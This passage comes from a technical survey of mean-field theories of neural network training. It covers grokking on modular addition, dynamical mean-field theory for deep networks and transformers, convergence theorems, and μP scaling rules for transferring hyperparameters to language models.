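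The delay comes from the size of the output weights a_i. A 1996 theorem by Peter Bartlett limits how much noise a two-layer network can fit. In this setting, the limit is proportional to the average size of the output weights divided by √N. The output weights must therefore grow to order √N before the network can memorize the noise, but with mean-field initialization they start at order 1 and grow slowly. The rest of the network adjusts quickly to their current size.

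Montanari and Urbani's proof guarantees a small gap between training and test error only for times well below N^(1/4). For 10,000 neurons, N^(1/4) is 10, compared with the 10,000 that the equations predict. The rest of the argument relies on the Gaussian approximation and on simulations. In the simulations, the theory described ordinary two-layer networks well when they were trained by stochastic gradient descent on 200-dimensional inputs. *Dynamical phenomena in nonlinear learning* (Montanari, 2025) reports the comparison for widths from 32 to 512.

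If the theory is right, the best time to stop training is at the end of the feature-learning phase, and larger networks start to overfit later, provided the dataset grows in proportion to the width. If the output weights instead start at order √N, as in the lazy regime, the network finds the best linear approximation to the target and then memorizes the noise without ever learning the direction w*.

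### Grokking on modular addition

Some networks memorize first and generalize much later. Power and colleagues reported this in 2022 in a small transformer and called it grokking. It has become the main test case for theories of sudden learning, partly because it resembles the sudden gains in ability that researchers have reported in language models.

The usual task is modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a clock with 97 hours, 90 + 10 = 3. There are 97² = 9,409 pairs of numbers to add, and the network trains on some of them and is tested on the rest. The original experiment, which *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reproduces, used half of the pairs for training.

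A transformer trained on addition modulo 113 in *ExPLAIND* (2025) shows the typical pattern. By about step 800, it got nearly all of the training sums right, but its accuracy on new sums was still close to zero. By step 1,939, it got all of the new sums right too. The delay depends on the amount of training data. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) used only 20 percent of the sums for training because its networks generalized without the delay when they had more.

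### A phase transition in a Bayesian theory

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, explain the suddenness as a change of phase, like the condensation of vapour into water. Their theory concerns networks trained by Langevin dynamics, the same mixture of random noise and weight decay (the pull towards zero) that Mei, Montanari and Nguyen used in their convergence proof. Such a network never settles. In the long run, it visits each setting of the weights θ with probability

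p(θ) ∝ exp( −|θ|²/(2v) − E(θ)/(2κ²) )

where E is the squared error on the training data, κ² is the noise level, and v is larger when the weight decay is weaker. Statisticians call this distribution a Bayesian posterior. The first term acts as a prior belief that weights are small, and the second favours weights that fit the data. The theory describes this final distribution and ignores the route by which training gets there.

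In the mean-field limit, self-consistency reduces the problem to the distribution of a single neuron. Let Φ measure how strongly the neuron has picked up a useful feature. For inputs of high dimension d,

p(Φ) ∝ exp( −d·S(Φ) )

where S does not grow with d. Because d is large, nearly all neurons sit at the lowest point of S. With little data or a lot of noise, that point is Φ = 0, and the neurons ignore the feature. With more data or less noise, a second valley deepens at some distance from zero. When it becomes as deep as the first, neurons begin to appear there, with almost none in between. Physicists call this kind of jump a first-order transition.

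The neurons don't all jump to learning the feature at once, because those that have learned it reduce the network's remaining error, which weakens the training signal for the others. Over a range of conditions, the network therefore contains both neurons that have learned the feature and neurons that haven't, much as droplets and vapour coexist while water condenses.

Rubin and colleagues solved the equations for modular addition on a clock with 401 hours, using 1,000 neurons. As they lowered the noise level, the mixed phase began at about 0.227 and ended at about 0.175. Over this narrow range, the gap between the network's output and the correct answers shrank by about 30 percent. The features that appeared were waves around the clock face, consistent with the weights Andrey Gromov had found in networks trained on the same task.

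The paper does not predict the fraction of the data at which grokking happens, although Dmitry and Lauren credit the theory with doing so. Its calculation for modular addition uses the complete addition table as training data and varies the noise. This leaves no unseen sums for testing, so the calculation explains why features appear suddenly but not why the network generalizes.

Rubin and colleagues compared the theory quantitatively with trained networks on a different task, in which the target has a linear and a cubic part that depend on the same direction. They trained 200 networks, each with 700 neurons, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples in the basic version. The networks began to learn the cubic part at a noise level of about 0.18, and this transition became sharper as the researchers scaled up the model. The weight distribution agreed well with the theory up to the transition. A fixed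 kernel would have needed about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part. The network apparently needed far fewer because it could reuse the direction it had found from the linear part.

*A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) tests a simplified theory of the same type on sparse parity. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s, and the right answer is the product of a few of them. The task is hard because no single entry gives any information about the answer. The theory predicts that a network learns nothing until the number of examples passes a threshold, and then suddenly starts to learn. For networks of 512 neurons trained by Langevin dynamics, the predicted threshold was roughly right, but beyond it the networks improved much faster than predicted.

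Göring and colleagues traced the theory's error to the assumption that the neurons respond only to an average. In the real network, a few neurons that start out better aligned with the task receive larger updates and become better aligned still. As they reduce the network's error, the other neurons have less to learn from, and weight decay shrinks them. Linear networks behave similarly, in that stronger modes grow faster. Göring and colleagues added this effect to the theory by letting the spread of the weights differ between input entries and adjust to the data. The new version matched the measured learning curves quantitatively. This match is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance, because they chose the correction to repair a known failure.

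*Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (2025) uses the Bayesian picture only to estimate how the number of examples a network needs scales with the size of the problem, because scaling exponents are often easier to predict than exact learning curves.

### Sampling and gradient descent

The main objection to these theories is that they describe Bayesian sampling, while engineers train networks by gradient descent, without adding carefully chosen noise or waiting for the weights to reach equilibrium. A more serious problem is that grokking is a delay during training, and a posterior distribution doesn't describe change over time. This omission matters most near a first-order transition, where a system can stay in its old state after another becomes more stable. For example, pure water can stay liquid well below its freezing point until a crystal happens to form, and knowing that ice is the stable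 state isn't enough to predict how long that will take.

Dmitry and Lauren reply that experiments with Bayesian learning frequently find structures similar to those from gradient-based training and are often easier to analyse. They add that DMFT covers gradient descent itself. Rubin and colleagues point out that more data and longer training often have similar effects on a network. They also trained 50 networks at each of three widths for 7 million passes over 600 examples. Reducing the width from 2,800 to 700 neurons caused the transition. At 700 neurons, the test loss stayed flat or rose slightly for a long time and then dropped sharply. So the transition and the delay occur together, at least in networks trained with the noisy method the theory assumes.

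### Grokking as a passage from lazy to rich training

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain the delay using ordinary gradient descent. In their account, a network that starts lazy first fits the training examples with the features it had at initialization. If those features suit the task badly, the network does poorly on new examples. But the features keep changing slowly, and the network eventually finds a solution that generalizes.

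Their simplest example is a target equal to the square of a D-dimensional input's component along one direction. A network that keeps its initial kernel would need on the order of D² examples to learn this target, but one that can change its features needs only about D. For D = 100, a network trained on between roughly 100 and 10,000 examples can therefore generalize only by changing its features. In this range, Kumar and colleagues saw the test loss rise at first, because the initial kernel favours linear functions and the target has no linear part. The loss fell after one or two thousand steps, when the neurons aligned with the target's direction.

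The account predicts that a large output multiplier α will lengthen the delay, because it makes training lazier, and that a small α will remove it. Kumar and colleagues confirmed this in their example, on handwritten digits, and in a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition with AdamW, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight. This is a stronger test than a match to one learning curve, because a single multiplier controlled the delay in very different networks. However, a one-layer transformer is much simpler than a large language model.

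Kumar and colleagues also trained a two-layer network of 100 neurons on modular addition without weight decay or added noise. The network still grokked, and its weights grew during training. Earlier explanations relied on weight decay to shrink the weights, so they can't account for this. The result is also a problem for a purely Bayesian explanation, because the network was not sampling from a posterior. However, *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), which formally analyzes the fast approach to the lazy solution and the slow drift away from it, notes that the transition tends to come much later and be less sharp without weight decay.

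A lazy start doesn't guarantee grokking. The lazy networks in Montanari and Urbani's model memorize the noise and never recover. According to Kumar and colleagues, grokking also requires initial features that suit the task poorly and a dataset large enough for generalization but not so large that training and test loss fall together. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for studying simplified linear models first, treats grokking as a special case of poor initialization, which engineers can avoid by starting with smaller weights.

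The Bayesian and lazy-to-rich accounts largely agree that the network behaves much like a fixed kernel before grokking and has features suited to the task afterwards. They disagree about whether the change has to be a phase transition. The linear network shows that growth from a tiny starting value can look sudden without one. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) similarly argues that delayed generalization and a sharp reorganization need not imply any particular type of transition, and cites a rival view in which the network relaxes slowly, like glass. It proposes to settle the question by comparing networks of different sizes and ruling out a smooth change.

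Neither account says how long a given network will take to grok. Kumar and colleagues list this among the limits of their work. For now, the best guide is a phenomenological law from *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), which fitted the time to grok in simple layered networks on modular arithmetic:

time to grok ∝ (share of the data used for training)^(−2.04) × (width)^(−0.27)

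Training on 41 percent more of the sums halves the time. Making the network about 13 times as wide would have the same effect. The paper predicts that data will matter more than width in other architectures too, but no one has yet measured the exponents for transformers.

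## Mean-field theory for deep networks and transformers

The picture of a network as a cloud of neurons fails when there is more than one hidden layer. A neuron in the second hidden layer has one incoming weight for every neuron in the first, so the dimension of its weight space grows with the network's width, and the cloud has no fixed limit. Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) avoids this problem by following each neuron's activations instead of its weights. For a fixed set of examples and training steps, the history of a neuron's activations has the same length at every width.

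### Two kernels and a random neuron

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, derived the DMFT equations for networks of any fixed depth. Their main order parameters are two kernels for each layer. The feature kernel compares the layer's activations on two inputs, possibly at two different times in training:

Φ_ℓ(x, t; x′, s) = (1/N) Σ_i φ_i(x, t) φ_i(x′, s)

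Here φ_i(x, t) is the activation of neuron i in layer ℓ on the input x at time t, and N is the width. The gradient kernel makes the same comparison for the gradients:

G_ℓ(x, t; x′, s) = (1/N) Σ_i g_i(x, t) g_i(x′, s)

where g_i(x, t) measures how strongly the network's output on x depends on the weighted sum entering neuron i. The definition includes a factor of N, because the effect of any single neuron on the output shrinks as the network widens.

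Together, the two kernels determine the neural tangent kernel K. The gradient for the weight from neuron j to neuron i in the next layer is proportional to g_i φ_j. To get K, one multiplies the gradients for two inputs and adds up the products over all the weights. The sum over i and the sum over j separate, which gives

K(x, x′) = Σ_ℓ G_{ℓ+1}(x, t; x′, t) Φ_ℓ(x, t; x′, t)

As in a two-layer network, K gives the rate at which the outputs change. If we know the kernels throughout training, we can therefore calculate all the network's predictions without knowing the weights.

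The kernels in turn come from the neurons. Let h_i be the weighted sum that enters neuron i. One part of it comes from the initial weights and the rest from all the updates since:

h_i(x, t) = u_i(x, t) + γ₀ ∫₀ᵗ Σ_x′ [ r(x′, s) Φ_{ℓ−1}(x, t; x′, s) + A(x, t; x′, s) ] g_i(x′, s) ds

The term u_i is the sum of the activations of the layer below, each multiplied by an independent random weight. When that layer has many neurons, u_i is Gaussian, and its correlations across inputs and times equal Φ_{ℓ−1}.

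The integral adds up the effects of past training updates on the neuron. Suppose the network made an error r on a photograph x′ at time s. The resulting update also affects how the neuron responds to another photograph x at a later time t. The effect is large if the layer below represents x at time t much as it represented x′ at time s, which is why the kernels need two times. The constant γ₀ sets the strength of feature learning and is the inverse of the output multiplier α in the two-layer experiments. At γ₀ = 0 the integral's contribution disappears and training is lazy.

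The correction A arises because backpropagation computes the gradients by sending signals back through the same weights that carried the activations forward. The gradients follow a similar equation that involves G_{ℓ+1}, the gradient kernel of the layer above.

Apart from the random terms, a neuron's equations contain only its own history and averages over whole layers. Since the neurons' initial weights are also independent, the neurons in a layer are independent samples of the same random process for given kernels, and averaging over that process must reproduce the kernels. Bordelon and Pehlevan solve the equations iteratively. They guess the kernels, draw many random neuron histories, average the products to get new kernels, and repeat. Weiss's calculation for the magnet works the same way, but with the single number m instead of functions of two inputs and two times.

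### The cost of a solution, and how well it fits

The equations no longer contain the width, but their size grows with the number of training examples P and time steps T. Each kernel is a table of (PT)² numbers, and solving for the kernels takes a number of operations proportional to (PT)³. Training an actual network of width N takes about PN²T operations, so solving the equations takes less computation only if N is much larger than PT.

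For 10 examples and 100 steps, PT is 1,000, and solving the theory's equations takes about as many operations as training a network with 1,000 neurons per layer. For 1,000 examples and 1,000 steps, each kernel has a trillion entries, and solving the equations takes about a million times as many operations as training the same network. Language model pretraining uses far more examples and steps, so nobody could solve the equations for it.

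Tests of the full solution have therefore been small. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained a network with three hidden layers of 2,500 neurons each on 10 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images. The theory matched the loss curves, the distribution of the neurons' inputs before and after training, and both kernels throughout training. When they varied the width, the agreement was nearly perfect at about 500 neurons per layer and above.

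Deep linear networks need no random sampling, because the equations reduce to matrix algebra. For a linear network with one hidden layer and uncorrelated inputs, they reduce to a single equation for the size e of the remaining error, which starts at y:

de/dt = −2e √(1 + γ₀²(y − e)²)

At γ₀ = 0, the error decays exponentially, as in the lazy regime. For large γ₀, the solution approaches the S-shaped curve that Saxe and colleagues found. With y = 1 and γ₀ = 10, for example, the error initially shrinks at a relative rate of 2, but once it has halved, the rate is about 10, because training has strengthened the relevant feature.

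Bordelon and Pehlevan also compared DMFT with approximations that need less computation, using a linear network with five hidden layers and 100 examples. One approximation froze the kernel, another left out the correction A, and a third assumed that feature learning was weak. All three worked when γ₀ was close to zero, but only the full theory was accurate over a wide range.

For a more realistic task, they tested a consequence of the theory without solving its equations: networks of different widths should learn in the same way if γ₀ stays the same. Convolutional networks, which are designed for images, had nearly the same loss and kernel curves with 250 and 500 channels (the counterpart of width) when they learned to tell boats from planes. This supports the claim that the networks are close to some limit, but it is a weaker test than predicting the curves.

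The derivation uses methods from physics that are not fully rigorous, but at γ₀ = 1 the result agrees with equations that Greg Yang and Edward Hu had obtained by a different method. The derivation also assumes that the numbers of examples and training steps stay fixed while the width goes to infinity.

### Wider heads or more heads

A transformer can be scaled up in several ways that lead to different limits. *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* (Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan, 2024) applies DMFT to three of them: larger heads, more heads and more layers.

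An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. To score how much one token should draw on another, the head takes the dot product of the first token's query and the second token's key. It turns these scores into weights that add up to 1 and returns the weighted average of the values. The length of the query and key vectors is the key/query dimension, d_k.

At initialization, queries and keys are unrelated, so their dot product is typically about √d_k in size, and the original transformer divides it by √d_k. But training can align queries with keys, and the dot product can grow in proportion to d_k. The maximal update parameterization (μP) therefore divides by d_k. With d_k = 64, a typical initial score is 1 under the original rule and 0.125 under μP. Bordelon and colleagues found that the original rule can still be used at finite d_k if the keys and queries are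 made to change more slowly. As d_k goes to infinity, however, only division by d_k gives a stable limit under stochastic gradient descent, because otherwise the gradients diverge after two or more steps.

In this limit, all the heads in a layer become identical, so a single head could do the same work. Their initial scores are zero, so each head begins by attending equally to every token available to it. After that, anything that could distinguish the heads is an average over infinitely many entries, and the random differences cancel. Bordelon and colleagues checked this in vision transformers, which process images as sequences of patches. After 2,500 training steps with 16 heads per layer, the variance of the scores across heads fell as 1/d_k² under μP scaling but did not fall under the original scaling. If a task requires several kinds of attention, enlarging the heads under μP may therefore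 add computation without much benefit.

Adding heads while keeping d_k fixed has the opposite effect. Each head has too few entries for its random differences to cancel, so the heads stay distinct throughout training. Each head's training depends on the others only through their combined effect on the residual stream. As the number of heads grows, they approach a distribution that changes during training, much like the distribution of neurons in a two-layer network. The model's output is not random in this limit because it averages over the random individual heads.

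To test convergence, Bordelon and colleagues trained two-layer vision transformers with d_k = 4 and increasing numbers of heads. They couldn't compute the infinite limit, so they approximated it with the average output of their largest models. Early in training, the squared difference from this average shrank in proportion to one over the number of heads. Later in training, it shrank more slowly as heads were added. This shows that the models approach a common limit, but not that the DMFT equations correctly describe it.

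They also trained small language models on web text for 10,000 steps. The base model had four layers, eight heads per layer and d_k = 8, and they enlarged one dimension at a time, up to 128 heads, a d_k of 128 or 64 layers. More heads lowered the loss under either scaling of the scores. A larger d_k helped substantially more under the original scaling, which fits the prediction that μP makes the heads more alike. Extra layers helped little. As the number of heads grew, the loss seemed to level off at around 5, or a typical probability of about 1 in 150 for the correct next token. These models were weak, and their training used Adam, for which Bordelon and colleagues have only approximate scaling arguments, while their exact equations cover stochastic gradient descent.

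### Smooth and diffusive residual streams

For the residual stream h of a transformer to have a limit as the number of layers L grows, the contribution of each block of attention heads or neurons has to shrink:

h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + (1/Lᵃ) · block_ℓ(h_ℓ)

The two main choices are a = 1/2 and a = 1, which multiply each block's output by 1/√depth and 1/depth.

At initialization, the blocks have independent random weights, so their outputs point in unrelated directions. The stream takes a random walk, and after L steps of length 1 it is typically about √L from its starting point. Multiplying each block's output by 1/√L keeps the total displacement near 1 at any depth. As L goes to infinity, the path becomes a Brownian motion, to which training adds a steady drift. In this limit, the stream is diffusive and follows a stochastic differential equation.

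With a multiplier of 1/L, where L is the depth, the random displacement is only about 1/√L, which is 0.125 for 64 layers and vanishes at infinite depth. In that limit, only the part of the blocks' outputs that points in a consistent direction moves the stream, so the stream follows a smooth path described by an ordinary differential equation. At initialization, the stream passes through an infinitely deep network of this kind unchanged.

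The multiplier also determines whether the blocks learn features. Suppose training has to shift the final stream by 1 and all L blocks push in the same direction, so each must contribute 1/L. With a multiplier of 1/L, each block's own output has to change by about 1. With 1/√L, a change of 1/√L is enough, which is 0.125 for 64 layers and approaches zero as L grows. In that limit, the weights inside each block are effectively frozen although the stream as a whole still changes, as in the lazy regime of a two-layer network.

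Each scaling therefore has a disadvantage. With 1/√depth, the network starts with a rich set of random features, but its blocks become lazy. If d_k also goes to infinity, the attention scores stay at zero throughout training, so attention just averages over tokens. With 1/depth, the blocks can learn, but the network starts with little structure. Consistent with this, when Bordelon and colleagues trained networks on images with 1/depth scaling, very deep models learned more slowly at first, although their final feature kernels were similar to those of shallower ones.

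### Depth as extra width

Chizat (2025) points out in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* that the DMFT calculations take the width to infinity before the depth, give no bound on the error of a finite network, and rely on heuristic arguments. Chizat proves an error bound for residual networks, which add each block's output to a running stream and include transformers.

Take a network with L blocks of M units each, where a unit is a neuron or an attention head. Chizat uses the 1/depth scaling, gradient descent on a finite dataset and a fixed number of steps. For a stream of fixed width and sufficiently smooth units, the output differs from its infinite limit by at most about

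1/L + 1/√(LM)

up to a constant. The first term is the error from replacing a smooth path by L straight steps. The second is the random sampling error, and it depends on the total number of units in the network. Because each block moves the stream only slightly, deviations in successive blocks average out just as they would within one wide block. A very deep network thus behaves as if it were infinitely wide, even when its blocks are narrow. Chizat confirmed this for networks with one hidden neuron per block, whose paths approached the predicted curve as the depth increased.

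The result makes the mean-field limit more plausible for transformers, which have only dozens of heads in each layer. If averaging happened only within one of Beam's layers, which have 48 heads each, the sampling error would be about 1/√48, or 14 percent. Averaging over all 2,496 heads in the model would reduce it to about 2 percent. Both figures omit unknown constants. For blocks of ordinary neurons, Chizat found that the error also depends on the width D of the residual stream. The sampling term becomes √(D/(LM)), where L is the number of layers and M is the number of neurons in each block. If M is close to D, the error is roughly 1/√L, which is again 14 percent for Beam's 52 layers.

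The diffusive limit is harder to prove, largely because backpropagation reuses the forward weights. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (Yao, Wu and Gao, 2025) solves this problem for residual networks with L blocks and a single weight matrix per block, assuming 1/√L scaling and stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time. Before training, the correlation between activations and gradients caused by this reuse disappears as the network widens. Training creates a new correlation that survives even at infinite width. But it contributes only order 1/L² per block, compared with 1/L for the main effect of learning, so its total over all blocks is of order 1/L and vanishes as L grows.

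Under further technical assumptions, they proved that the network converges to a pair of stochastic equations, one for the activations and one for the gradients, with separate random weights in the two directions. They also tested this separation on CIFAR-10 by comparing each network with a version whose backward pass had its own random initial weights but received the same updates as the forward weights. The two versions had nearly the same loss curves with 1/√depth scaling, even at moderate depth, but not in residual networks without a depth multiplier.

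It is unclear whether this simplification carries over to transformers. Bordelon and colleagues' equations for transformers with 1/√depth scaling still contain correction terms from the shared weights, but transformer blocks are more complicated than the blocks Yao and colleagues studied.

### A mean field over tokens

The averages so far have been over neurons or heads, which are parts of the model. Tokens can form a mean field too, because an attention head responds to a weighted average over all the tokens it can see. Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues (2026), in *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers*, use both kinds of average at once. Let τ run from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last. The vector x_i of token i then changes as

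dx_i/dτ = ∫ head_θ[μ_τ](x_i) ρ_τ(dθ)

where θ stands for the weights of one head, ρ_τ is the distribution of heads at depth τ, and μ_τ is the distribution of the token vectors there.

The distributions of tokens and attention heads both obey continuity equations like the one for the neurons of a two-layer network. The heads move during training, so a mean field over them, or over any other parameters, is a theory of learning. The tokens move from layer to layer while the model reads one text with fixed weights, so a mean field over tokens describes what a given model computes. Researchers have used the token equation to prove, for example, that attention can make tokens cluster as they pass through the layers.

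The mean field over parameters is an approximation that improves with the number of heads, but the equation for tokens is exact for any number of tokens, because the attention formula depends only on the distribution of token vectors. This lets Barboni and colleagues prove results that hold for texts of any length, even infinite ones.

However, the token equation requires every token to attend to the same distribution. The language models behind chatbots use a causal mask, which prevents each token from attending to later ones. The tenth token attends to ten tokens and the thousandth to a thousand, so a single distribution μ_τ can't describe the input to both. The theory in this form applies to image models and models that fill in missing words, but not to models that generate text from left to right.

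### How closely finite transformers follow the limit

Several theorems bound the difference between a finite transformer in training and its mean-field limit. Gao, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Global Convergence in Training Large-Scale Transformers*, treat the most complete architecture, with alternating attention and feed-forward layers. The model reads a sequence of bounded size and predicts a single number, and the loss is the squared error averaged over the whole population of possible inputs. Training is by gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) with weight decay, and the layers use 1/depth scaling. With M units per layer, the gap between the outputs at any fixed time is at most about

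1/L + √(log(L + 1)/M)

up to a constant. Unlike Chizat's bound, this one doesn't benefit from averaging across layers, so a deep model still needs wide layers.

Large language models usually train with AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from its rescaled gradient steps. Gibson and Reisinger (2026), in *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers*, proved convergence for this optimizer. Their model has attention layers only, without a causal mask or normalization, and uses 1/depth scaling. The initial weights and the inputs must be bounded, each training batch is a fresh random sample, and the loss must be smooth. With H heads per layer, the error after a fixed number of steps is of order

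1/L + 1/(L^(1/3) · √H)

The bound holds for all inputs of bounded size, including those not in the training data, and doesn't worsen with the number of tokens.

Weight decay is essential to the proof. An attention head multiplies several weight matrices together, so its sensitivity to its weights grows with the cube of their size. If the weights were unbounded, the standard argument would give an error bound that is a triple exponential in the number of steps. But AdamW's rescaled steps have a limited size, so for large weights the decay is stronger than the step, and the weights stay within fixed limits. Gibson and Reisinger leave the 1/√depth case open for transformers. In that case, the gradient at one layer depends on the random weights of the layers above it, which the usual theory of stochastic equations does not easily handle.

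*A Mean-Field Analysis of Multi-Head Self-Attention under Cross-Entropy Training* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) is closer to language models in two other ways, since it includes the causal mask and uses cross-entropy, the pretraining loss. However, its model is a single attention layer without feed-forward neurons, a residual stream or normalization, and the map from the layer's output to token probabilities stays fixed. The analysis also requires the inputs and weights to stay within bounded regions.

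Like the neurons in the two-layer theory, the heads move downhill on a landscape, but this landscape depends on the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct token instead of the squared-loss error r(x). Huan and Yuan bound the gap between stochastic gradient descent with finitely many heads and the limiting equation over any fixed period. They also show that the lowest loss achievable with H heads is within C/√H of the lowest achievable with infinitely many.

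For a model of Beam's size, Gao and colleagues' formula would give about 0.31 and Gibson and Reisinger's about 0.06. These figures leave out the constants, which depend on the length of training and, according to Gao and colleagues, may grow exponentially with it. The theorems establish that the limits exist and how the error falls with size, but they aren't enough to show that a particular language model is close to its limit. None of them covers a deep transformer with a causal mask.

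### When training reaches the lowest loss

Staying close to the limit helps optimization only if the limit reaches a low loss. Gao and colleagues prove a global convergence theorem similar to Chizat and Bach's theorem for two-layer networks. If the distribution of the weights converges and some further conditions hold, the loss eventually gets as close to zero as the network's finite size and the weight decay allow.

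Either the attention layers or the feed-forward layers must be able to approximate any continuous function, and the output of those layers must be proportional to some of their weights. The weights must also stay bounded, and their final distribution must cover a wide enough range of values at one or more depths. Under these conditions, as in the two-layer case, training can't have stopped while any error remained.

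Chizat and Bach derived coverage at every finite time from the initial distribution, but Gao and colleagues assume it for the final distribution and acknowledge that such conditions are hard to justify. The theorem therefore explains how a large transformer could avoid bad local minima, but a practitioner can't check beforehand whether it will.

Barboni and colleagues replace these assumptions with conditions on the start of training. They study gradient flow on a dataset of n examples, with a loss such as the squared distance between an output token and its target. The model has only attention layers, with 1/depth scaling and a fixed key matrix. Let λ₀ measure how well the initial tangent kernel separates the training examples. If λ₀ is positive and the initial loss is below a constant times (λ₀/n)³, the loss decays exponentially to zero, at a rate proportional to λ₀/n.

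The proof shows that the weights don't move far enough during training to stop the loss from falling. A positive λ₀ makes the loss fall quickly at first. If the loss is also small, the weights move only a short distance as it falls, so the kernel can still distinguish the examples and the loss keeps falling.

Barboni and colleagues show that the kernel condition holds for many kinds of token distributions, including almost any finite set of randomly placed tokens. The condition on the initial loss is much more restrictive. Even if λ₀ stayed the same, going from 10 examples to 1,000 would lower the permitted loss by a factor of a million, and there is no reason to expect standard initialization to produce such a small loss. The argument also resembles the one for lazy training, because it guarantees success only when the weights can stay near their starting point. The theorem therefore applies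 where features need to change least, even though the model allows them to change substantially.

Huan and Yuan find that, with the cross-entropy loss, training can stop before reaching the optimum, as it can in a two-layer network. This can happen when every head is at a flat point of the landscape, even if the landscape is lower elsewhere. All the heads may gather at one such point, and Huan and Yuan give a test, based on the curvature there, for whether they will return to it after a small disturbance. Even if they do return, the loss can be higher than it would be with the best distribution of heads.

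## Scaling rules for hyperparameters, tested on language models

Engineers can use the mean-field limit without solving its equations. Two networks of different widths that are both close to the same limit should train in much the same way, so the same hyperparameters should work best for both. An engineer can then find the best learning rate on small models and use it for a single large run, a practice called hyperparameter transfer.

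Hyperparameters tuned on a narrow network work for a wider one only if networks approach a suitable limit as they widen. With the usual initialization and the same learning rate at every width, they don't, because the outputs after a single training step grow with width. The maximal update parameterization (μP) is a set of scaling rules that prevents this growth. Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced it in 2021 to study feature learning at infinite width.

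### Deriving the rules

μP follows from one requirement. As the width n grows, every activation must stay of order one, and so must the change that a training step makes to it. Take a neuron in a hidden layer that receives n activations, each about 1 in size:

h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_n x_n

At initialization the random terms partly cancel, as in a two-layer network, so h is of order one if the weights have size 1/√n (variance 1/n), which is the standard choice.

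The changes made by training don't cancel. The gradient for w_j is proportional to x_j, so each weight moves in a direction that matches its own activation. Adam rescales the gradients so that every weight moves by about the learning rate η, however small its gradient. On the same example, the n changes add up to about nη, so η has to shrink as 1/n to keep the total from growing with n.

The input weights of a language model form the embedding, a table with one list of numbers for each token. The model looks up a token's list without summing over the width, so the initial size of these weights and their learning rate should not depend on n.

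The output weights turn the final residual stream into a score for each possible next token. Each score is a sum over n entries, so the learning rate again shrinks as 1/n. Gradients reach the stream through the output weights, so the changes they make to it tend to line up with those weights. If the weights started at size 1/√n, a change of order one in every entry would shift the score by n · 1/√n = √n. They need to start at size 1/n instead, or variance 1/n², which is the same 1/N factor as in the two-layer mean-field network.

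| Weights | Initial variance, standard | Initial variance, μP | Adam learning rate, standard | Adam learning rate, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (embedding) | constant | constant | constant | constant |
| Hidden | 1/n | 1/n | constant | 1/n |
| Output | 1/n | 1/n² | constant | 1/n |

μP also divides attention scores by d_k instead of √d_k.

Suppose the best learning rate for the hidden layers is 0.004 at width 256. A network of width 4,096 is 16 times as wide, so the rule gives a learning rate of 0.004/16 = 0.00025. The product nη is about 1 in both networks. With a learning rate of 0.004, the product would be about 16 in the wider network. The embedding's learning rate does not change. The standard deviation of the initial weights falls by a factor of 4 in the hidden layers and 16 in the output layer.

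Lowering a single learning rate for the whole network would make the embedding train too slowly. At width 4,096, a rate low enough for the hidden layers would train the embedding at one sixteenth of its proper speed.

### The first tests on language models

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, worked out the rules for Adam and tested whether good settings transfer, starting with small image classifiers. Under standard scaling, the best learning rate changed by roughly a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192. Under μP, the best rate at width 128 was also the best at 8,192.

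Their largest test used the 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. They shrank its width from 4,096 to 256, which left about 40 million weights, and tried random combinations of settings on this small model. The search used 7 percent as much compute as pretraining the large model. With the transferred settings, the large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 when they retrained it with the original settings, and its test results were comparable to those of the original 13-billion-weight GPT-3.

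Some of the gain may come from two other differences between the models. The retrained model used a different method of representing token positions by mistake, and the μP model needed higher numerical precision because its training had kept diverging. The results for BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, are easier to interpret. With settings copied from a 13-million-weight model using μP, the 350-million-weight version reached a test loss of 1.683, against 1.731 for a well-tuned version of the same size. Training diverged when the settings were copied without μP.

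Companies soon adopted the method. *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several language models whose published recipes use variants of μP, and notes that the configuration files of xAI's Grok-2 suggest it does too. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), extensive experiments by Lingle confirmed that transfer works but showed that it is sensitive to some details of the architecture. Researchers now routinely use transfer to save computation. In *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026), for example, the best learning rate at width 128 was close to the best at widths up to 1,024, with a difference in loss of at most 0.8 percent.

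### Comparing networks of different widths

If μP works because networks of different widths are close to a common limit, they should be similar in more than their best learning rates. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, trained μP networks of many widths and compared their losses, predictions on individual examples and internal features. They used the widest network as a stand-in for an infinite one, which they couldn't train.

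The width at which networks behaved alike depended on the task. On a set of 5 million small images, a width of 128 was enough for nearly identical loss curves through a full pass over the data. ImageNet, a harder collection of photographs, required a width of about 512. Transformers trained on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, required about 4,000, which is within the range of real language models, since the largest GPT-3 has a width of 12,288. Attention patterns also became more alike as the transformers widened.

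On the harder tasks, networks of different widths started out with the same loss curve, but the narrower ones then fell behind, one after another. Vyas and colleagues checked whether this was noise from the random initialization by averaging the outputs of many narrow networks. The average still did worse than one wide network, so narrow networks have a systematic disadvantage. Repeating the training data made the differences between widths larger.

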